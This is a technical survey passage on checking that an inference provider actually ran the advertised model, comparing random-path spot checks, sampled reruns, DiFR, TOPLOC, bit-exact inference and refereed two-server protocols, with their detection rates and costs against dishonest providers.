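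The difference is large when layers vary in size. ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers of weights, has about 2.5 million nodes for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and about two thirds of them are in the first five layers. When it sorts images into two classes, its last layer has only two nodes. If the server raises one of those two scores, checking a path catches the change half the time, while checking 18 isolated nodes catches it less than once in 100,000 attempts.

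### Three levels of security

The paper defines a level of soundness between the two introduced in the first section, other-model soundness and full soundness. The three levels differ in what a dishonest server may return and commit to.

| Level | Answer the server returns | Trace it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Other-model soundness | Another model's answer | That model's genuine trace |
| Strong other-model soundness | Another model's answer | Anything |
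| Full soundness | Anything | Anything |

Strong other-model soundness covers a provider that runs a cheaper model but forges a trace that fits the advertised model. Raising the dog score or changing b₁ falls under full soundness.

Anchuri and colleagues write that their analysis of the first level extends to full soundness for models with only two possible answers, because a server can only flip the answer. The small network is a counterexample. It has two classes, and the server flipped the answer with a trace that no model had produced, which was possible because limiting the answers does not limit the traces.

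### The trace-separation theorem

The theorem for the first level needs two conditions:

- **Trace separation.** If two models' outputs for an input differ by at least δ_out, their traces differ by at least δ_trace, except with probability ε_sep.
- **A good test.** If a trace differs from the honest one by at least δ_trace, the test accepts it with probability at most ε_tst.

A false answer can then pass only if the two traces were unusually close or the test missed the difference, so

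soundness error ≤ ε_sep + ε_tst

If ε_sep is 1% and ε_tst is 5%, at most 6% of such false answers pass. The paper describes how to estimate these quantities but reports no estimates.

The theorem does not apply to answers that differ by less than δ_out, to substitute models unlike the ones used for the estimates, or to forged traces. Forged traces are a problem because the test checks whether nodes follow from their parents, not how far the trace is from the honest one. When the server changed b₁, three of the eight values became wrong, but only one node failed its check. In a deep network, altering one node in an early layer can change almost every later value while only that node fails its check, so a trace can be far from the honest one and still pass on nearly every path.

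### How far apart the traces of two models are

Anchuri and colleagues measured trace separation on several pairs of networks. For each layer, they took the values that each model's previous layer had produced, passed both through the *correct* model's weights, and recorded the difference:

separation value = |φ(W a) − φ(W ã)|

Here W is the correct model's weights for that layer, φ is the activation function, and a and ã are the two models' values in the previous layer. The result was then averaged over the nodes of a path.

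The main test compared two ResNet-18 classifiers, one trained to distinguish cats from dogs and the other to distinguish dogs from squirrels. It covered 50 random paths for each of 3,522 photographs of dogs, or 176,100 paths in total.

| Difference between the ResNet-18 networks | Photographs | Smallest path average | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, or dogs and squirrels | 3,522 | 0.070 | Not given |
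| Same task, trained on different photographs of dogs | 2,509 | 0.081 | 0.302 |
| Different pairs of dog breeds | 26 | 0.089 | 0.240 |

In the main test, both networks classified dogs with at least 95% accuracy, so they usually gave the same answer. Their traces still differed, though hardly at all in the first layer.

The language-model test compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 pieces of text. The two models' weights differ by only about 5%. The average separation rose from about 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks of layers to 0.267 in the last.

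These figures are evidence that traces differ, but they are not detection rates. The separation value compares the substitute's trace with the honest one, which the verifier does not have. In the small network, changing b₁ gives a separation value of 2 at the cat node (6 instead of 4), although that node passes the check. Raising the dog score makes the dog node fail the check, but the separation value is zero everywhere because every node still has honest parents.

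Anchuri and colleagues write that their test never missed a model with very different behaviour. This is plausible, because a model with different weights will fail the check at most nodes where the weights matter. But the 176,100 paths came from one pair of networks, so they are weak evidence about other pairs.

Detection also depends on how much rounding error the verifier tolerates. Anchuri and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.0001 for a tiny test network. Llama-2-7B would need a larger tolerance because it ran with 16-bit numbers, which can round a value near 1 by up to 0.0005. The rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer, though, because each check starts from the server's own committed values. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tested similar local checks on five language models and found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix products.

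### Attempts to forge a trace

To test the stronger levels, Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces. They started from a false answer and either inverted the layers or searched numerically for internal values that would lead to it. In a test closer to full soundness, they swapped the highest and lowest scores from the chat version of Llama-2-7B and searched for internal values that would produce the swapped scores.

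None of the forgeries reproduced the honest values. On Llama-2-7B, the smallest path average was 0.373 for the numerical search and 0.031 for the swapped scores. In the tiny network, no forgery by inversion came within 0.0001 of the honest values in all layers, but 73% came within 0.1, so a loose tolerance would be risky.

However, the forgery tests are harder for a dishonest server than the protocol is, because they require it to reproduce the honest values. The protocol only requires a trace in which nearly every node follows from its parents, and changing b₁ achieved that without any search. Swapping the highest and lowest scores is also an extreme change, and a server that swapped two nearly tied scores would have to change much less.

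### One altered node among thousands

Anchuri and colleagues state the main limit themselves. If the server alters one node in a layer of width N, a random path goes through it with probability 1/N. With k independent paths, the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k

For N = 4,096, the width of Llama-2-7B's main layers, this gives:

| Paths | Chance of finding the altered node |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
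| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% |
| 2,839 | 50% |
| 12,270 | 95% |
| 18,861 | 99% |

Llama-2-7B also has layers with 11,008 nodes, for which the verifier would need about 2.7 times as many paths.

The chance of finding the node equals the share of the layer that the verifier recalculates. The 12,270 paths repeat many nodes, and a verifier that avoided repeats would need only 3,892 paths for a 95% chance. Either way, it recalculates 95% of the layer, which saves little computation compared with running the model.

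A single altered node may need an extreme value to change the answer, so the verifier could look for outliers among the values of all parents, which it receives even for those it does not recalculate. Anchuri and colleagues mention choosing nodes adaptively as future work. A verifier that has stored row products from the owner could instead use Freivalds' check on the opened values to test all 4,096 nodes at once.

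### Replayed, random and altered answers

The paper does not test replayed or random answers. Except for model substitution, the chances in this table follow from the protocol's design.

| Attack | False nodes in the trace | Chance that one path finds one |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Most of the first layer | High |
| Random output with an invented trace | Nearly all | Close to 100% |
| One of ten scores raised | One output node | 10% |
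| One hidden node altered | One of N | 1/N |
| Another model | Most nodes in the late layers | High, judging by the separation values |

In a replay, the old trace contains the old photograph, which the verifier notices at the end of the path. The server could substitute the new photograph, but the old first-layer values would not follow from it. Some nodes would still pass, because ReLU may set them to zero for both photographs. If a quarter of the first-layer nodes pass, the verifier would miss the replay with five paths about once in 1,000 attempts. As with Freivalds' check, detection does not depend on whether the two photographs show the same class.

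A server also cannot skip much of the computation without a high risk of detection. If it makes up 10% of the values in each of 18 layers, one randomly checked path misses all the made-up values with probability 0.9^18, or 15%, and three such paths all miss them with probability 0.3%.

The protocol is weakest against targeted manipulation. The verifier can improve the 10% detection rate for a raised score by recalculating all ten output nodes, which uses only 5,120 weights in ResNet-18. But the server can alter a hidden node instead.

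### Sampling whole blocks

*Seal, Then Sample* makes a single false node easier to catch by sampling larger pieces. It divides Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and requires a full cryptographic proof for each selected chunk, so one false node anywhere in a selected chunk leads to rejection. Each audit checks the first and last chunks and three random ones from the other 161. A single bad chunk among those 161 has a 3/161 chance of selection, or 1.9%, so it takes 37 independent audits to have a 50% chance of finding it and 160 to have a 95% chance. Each audit is also slow, as the proof for five chunks took 1,259 seconds, not counting the inference.

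Song's guarantee covers only large-scale cheating. In the default setting, the server proves 105 random samples from each of three groups of operations. If half the work in a group is bad, the probability that every sample misses it is 2^−105. Even a server that makes 2^64 attempts would have only about a 2^−41 chance of succeeding. The guarantee does not cover a server that falsifies slightly less than half of the work, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output after an honest run.

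### Costs on Llama-2-7B

Anchuri and colleagues compared their protocol with zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof of the whole computation. They ran both on a computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card and took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 ms | 388.3 s |
| Time to verify | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

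Committing was about 67,000 times as fast as proving, and verification was 190 times as fast, but the proof was 19 times as large. It contains about 0.1 MB of hashes and 192 rows of 4,096 values, which compress from 3.14 MB to 1.6 MB. The weights for the checked nodes roughly double the total.

The ratio of 67,000 probably overstates the advantage, because the committed trace was for a text of only 64 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM's code does not support prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens, and that a proof for a prompt of that length took 33.6 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor. If the time to commit grows in proportion to the length of the text, 1,024 tokens would take about 93 milliseconds, and the path protocol would be about 360 times as fast as zkLLM, although on a different processor.

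Full proofs have also become faster. Solberg reports that Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, taking 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM. Both systems check every step, so they detect even a single altered node.

The 3.4 MB figure is for one path. Additional paths can reuse the same rows of values but need new weights, so 100 paths would take roughly 170 MB. Checking them would detect a single altered node 2.4% of the time.

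Every path also reveals some of the model to the verifier. A customer who collected 2,839 paths would have half the weights of each 4,096-node layer, by the formula for altered nodes. A provider that keeps its weights private would object. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that the path's calculations are correct without revealing the numbers. Song's system hides the model this way. A version with 153 samples took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

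## Running the model again on a sample of answers or on a second server

Spot checks recompute a few nodes from every run. A verifier with the weights and a machine large enough to hold them can instead rerun the whole model on a few answers. A rerun exposes replayed, random and altered answers, and it needs no planted secrets, trained detector or execution trace. A check that takes less computation per answer is therefore worth using only if it catches more bad answers than random reruns would with the same total computation.

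### Rerunning 1% of answers

Rerunning 1% of the answers takes 1% of the inference computation, about as much as HashCheck took for AlexNet. If every rerun of a false answer exposes it, the formula for repeated checking gives a 1 − 0.99^m chance of catching a server that returns m false answers. The chance is 1% for a server that falsifies one answer. A server that falsifies every answer has a 50% chance of being caught within 69 answers, 95% within 299 and 99% within 459.

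The table shows how many answers the verifier needs for a 95% chance of catching the server, both with this method and with CheckNet at the invented setting used earlier (80% detection and 20% false alarms).

| Share of answers that are false | CheckNet on every answer | Rerunning 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 299 |
| 50% | About 25 | 598 |
| 10% | About 530 | 2,995 |
| 1% | About 49,000 | About 30,000 |

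CheckNet catches a server that cheats often much sooner than reruns do. Reruns work better against a server that cheats rarely, because a single failed rerun is strong evidence, whereas CheckNet's verdict depends on a small rise in rejections. CheckNet is more likely to detect any single false answer, but it also rejects a fifth of the honest answers.

The verifier's machine can be slow, since it processes only one answer in a hundred. The verifier must choose the sample after the answers arrive, or at least keep the choice secret.

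### Why honest runs differ

Two honest runs of the same network often give slightly different scores, because rounding makes a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit numbers, which are 32 apart just below 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets is −65,503. The nearest 16-bit number is −65,504, so the 1 disappears.

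Different processors add numbers in different orders. Badash and colleagues found that the matrix units in Nvidia's Ampere processors add eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while those in the newer Hopper processors add all 16 at once and keep one more binary digit. The order can also change on a single machine, because the software arranges the work differently depending on how many requests it processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large language model, with random word choice switched off, gave 80 different replies to one prompt sent 1,000 times.

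### Setting a tolerance

To allow for this noise, the verifier can run the genuine model on the same inputs on every permitted type of processor. It records how far the scores differ and sets a tolerance, ε, slightly above the largest difference. It then accepts an answer if every score is within ε of the score the verifier computed.

A server can use the tolerance to change the class only if the two highest scores are nearly equal. Let y_1 be the highest score in the verifier's run and y_2 any other score. The server can lower the first by at most ε and raise the second by at most ε, so the gap in its answer is at least

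(y_1 − y_2) − 2ε

If the verifier's top two scores, y_1 and y_2, differ by more than 2ε, no accepted answer can change the class. With ε = 0.01, this holds for a photograph with scores of (4.0, 2.0, 1.0). But if the verifier's scores are (4.000, 3.985, 1.000), the server can return (3.992, 3.993, 1.000), which passes the check and changes the class to dog. The verifier can identify such photographs from the gap in its own scores.

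*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* applies the same rule to rounding a whole model. In a test on a small language model, rounding to whole numbers changed the scores by up to 0.21, so the top choice could not change if it led the runner-up by more than 0.42. The top choice stayed the same at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties.

The rule also works when the server returns only a class. The verifier computes its own scores and accepts the class if that class's score is within 2ε of the highest.

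### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues built a check for language models on this kind of gap. A language model's reply is a series of classifications, because for each token the model scores a vocabulary of more than 100,000 possible tokens and the server picks one. To vary the replies, the server usually adds random noise to the scores before it picks the highest:

z_i = y_i + T × g_i

Here y_i is the model's score for token i, g_i is the noise and T is the *temperature*, which controls how random the replies are. The noise comes from a *seed*, a starting number for the random generator. If the verifier knows the seed, it can reproduce the noise and should nearly always pick the same token. DiFR's statistic for each token is

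margin = z of the verifier's token − z of the server's token

Suppose there are only three tokens, cat, dog and horse, with scores of 4.0, 3.9 and 1.0. With noise of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3 and T = 1, the totals are 4.2, 4.4 and 0.7, so the verifier picks dog. The margin is 0 if the server also returned dog, 0.2 if it returned cat and 3.7 if it returned horse. Rounding might explain a margin of 0.2 but not one of 3.7.

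The verifier caps very large margins, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. It can process the prompt and the finished reply together, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the reply again token by token.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts each. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model to check, when the server had changed one setting. The figures are average detection rates at false alarm rates of up to 1%, reconstructed from the published partial AUCs, assuming they use the standard scaling.

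| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights cut to 4 bits | Stored attention values cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 59% | 8% | 0% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Cutting the weights to 4 bits is a common way to save memory and computation. The paper's main result for detecting this change is an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. The AUC is 0.977 when restricted to false alarm rates below 1%. The small temperature change went undetected because the verifier had to accept several hardware setups, and the noise from these setups hid the change. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, it detected even this change within a few thousand tokens.

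The tests included one adaptive server, which ran a 4-bit model and lowered the temperature until the average probability of its tokens under the right model looked correct. A simpler check that measures only this average did little better than guessing, but DiFR still detected the 4-bit model.

Karvonen and colleagues also audited five public services that offer Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, so they did not need a seed. Two services matched their advertised precision. The other three differed more, but at least two of them used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest service could evade this check by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

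### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's internal values instead of its choice of tokens. For every 32 tokens, the server sends a code made from the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer. The verifier runs the model on the prompt and reply, finds the largest values and checks that they match the server's within a tolerance.

The code is short because it stores a polynomial instead of a list of positions and values. If the two largest values were 5 at position 2 and 9 at position 4, the server could send the coefficients of 2x + 1, which passes through both points. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own largest values. With 128 values, the code takes 258 bytes, whereas the full layer for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 262,000 bytes at 16 bits per value.

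*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in a project that trained a language model on text generated by computers it did not control. Checking the text was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. The project could reduce the checking work further by checking only a random sample of batches, since the computers' owners did not know which batches it would check and faced a penalty for invalid work.

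Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on substituted models, altered prompts and lower precision. Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as reduced precision. Their version compresses the internal values with random projections, much as g does in HashCheck, but keeps the totals instead of only their signs. It detected the 4-bit Qwen model with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

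### Which attacks these tests cover

The tests in DiFR and TOPLOC mainly cover model substitution, the most likely way for a commercial provider to save money. They don't cover the three attacks directly.

TOPLOC's test with altered prompts comes closest to a replay, because the server computed the internal values on a different input. DiFR's closest test to random output simulates a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignores the model's scores and picks at random among the leading candidates. When the bug picked between Qwen3-30B-A3B's top two tokens, the average margin did not reveal it. A version that counted only the largest margins detected it perfectly from 10,000 tokens, about 100 of which would be random picks.

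A targeted change to one token is harder to detect. Even a margin of 10 raises the average over 10,000 tokens by only 0.001, while honest averages for this model ranged from about 0 to 0.02 on different processors. The verifier could look at the largest single margin instead. Only about one honest token in 100,000 had a margin above 2.42 on matching processors, but on another type of processor that threshold rose to 9.13.

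Codes computed from the model's internal values do not detect such a change. The server can write any reply, run the right model over it and send a genuine code. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the code proves only that the values match the text, not that the model generated the text.

An image classifier gives one answer per photograph, so the verifier cannot average over thousands of tokens to judge a single answer. But if the server returns its full output vector, the verifier can compare every score directly and needs neither method.

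### Removing the noise

If honest runs always produced exactly the same scores, the verifier could set its tolerance to zero. The server could send a digest of its scores, and the verifier could reject any answer whose digest differed from its own. A single mismatch, even from a swap of two nearly tied scores, would show that the server had not run the computation it reported.

Badash and colleagues reproduce the rounding of Nvidia's matrix units on an ordinary processor. They fed carefully chosen numbers to the units to discover the order of addition and the rounding rules, then wrote a program that follows them. All 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices matched to the last bit, and so did larger products. The server does not have to change anything, but the verifier must know which processor the server used.

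The program takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a laptop processor, or roughly 1.4 billion multiplications per second at 16-bit precision. ResNet-50 uses 4 billion multiplications to process a photograph, which would take about 3 seconds at that speed. That is fast enough for a small sample, but Badash and colleagues have not yet reproduced a whole model, and convolutions need further work.

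*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference can be rerun exactly without slowing the server. The operator has to record the processor type, the exact weights and the number of requests in each batch. The software must also avoid operations in which parallel threads add to one total in whatever order they finish. An honest operator that recorded the wrong batch size could fail the check.

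The other approach is to run the model in whole numbers, because the order of addition does not affect an integer sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* reports identical results for a small language model on Apple and AMD processors. A model with 107 billion weights, split across three machines, gave bit-for-bit the same output as it did on one machine. The server has to agree to use this version, which is no faster than ordinary arithmetic. Both runs must also use the same batches, because the rounding scale depends on the largest value in each batch.

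### Asking two servers

The verifier can check every answer without running the model itself by sending each photograph to two servers. It accepts the answer if they agree, and otherwise recomputes a single step to find out which server is wrong. This is called *refereed checking*, and it works if at least one server is honest.

In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each server commits to its execution trace, and the verifier uses binary search to find the first difference between the traces. In the eight-value network from the previous section, that difference is at b₁, which the dishonest server changes from 2 to 4 before computing the rest correctly.

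| Position | 1 (x₁) | 2 (x₂) | 3 (a₁) | 4 (a₂) | 5 (b₁) | 6 (b₂) | 7 (cat) | 8 (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Dishonest server | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

1. The verifier compares the traces at position 4. They agree up to there, so the first difference must come later.
2. It compares them at position 6, where they differ.
3. It compares them at position 5, where they also differ. The first difference is therefore b₁.
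4. It recalculates b₁ = a₁ − a₂ = 3 − 1 = 2 and accepts the honest server's answer.

At position 6, both servers have the value 1 for b₂, so comparing the values alone would mislead the search. Each entry in the commitment therefore also contains a hash of all earlier values, so two entries match only if the traces agree up to that point.

The last step always settles the dispute. Both servers agree on the values that feed into the disputed node, because those values come earlier in the trace, and the weights must match the owner's published digest, so only one of the two results can be correct. A replay also fails, because the verifier compares the input values with its own photograph.

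Each comparison halves the remaining range, so searching ResNet-18's trace of 2.5 million nodes takes about 22 comparisons. This search always finds a single altered node in a layer of 4,096, whereas checking a random path finds it only 0.02% of the time.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to larger steps. The servers hash the inputs and outputs of each *operator*, such as a matrix product, and the verifier recomputes only the first operator where the servers' hashes differ. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

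Rounding is a bigger problem here than in an ordinary rerun. Two honest servers with different processors would get different results almost from the first step, and the referee would wrongly blame one of them. Arun and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order of additions on every processor. On data-centre processors, this made inference take 58% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. Using two servers therefore takes about three to four times the computation of one ordinary run. *TAO* (2025) keeps ordinary arithmetic and gives each operator its own tolerance. When the search reaches a single operator, the referee checks the result against a mathematical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose, a committee votes using error ranges measured in honest runs.

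If both servers return the same false answer, there is no dispute and the verifier accepts it. If they return different false answers, the search exposes one and the verifier accepts the other. Arun and colleagues warn that two providers may also fail together if they rent the same data centre. The customer should therefore choose companies that share neither owners nor machines. Each server should also commit to its answer before it can see the other's, so that neither can skip the work by copying.
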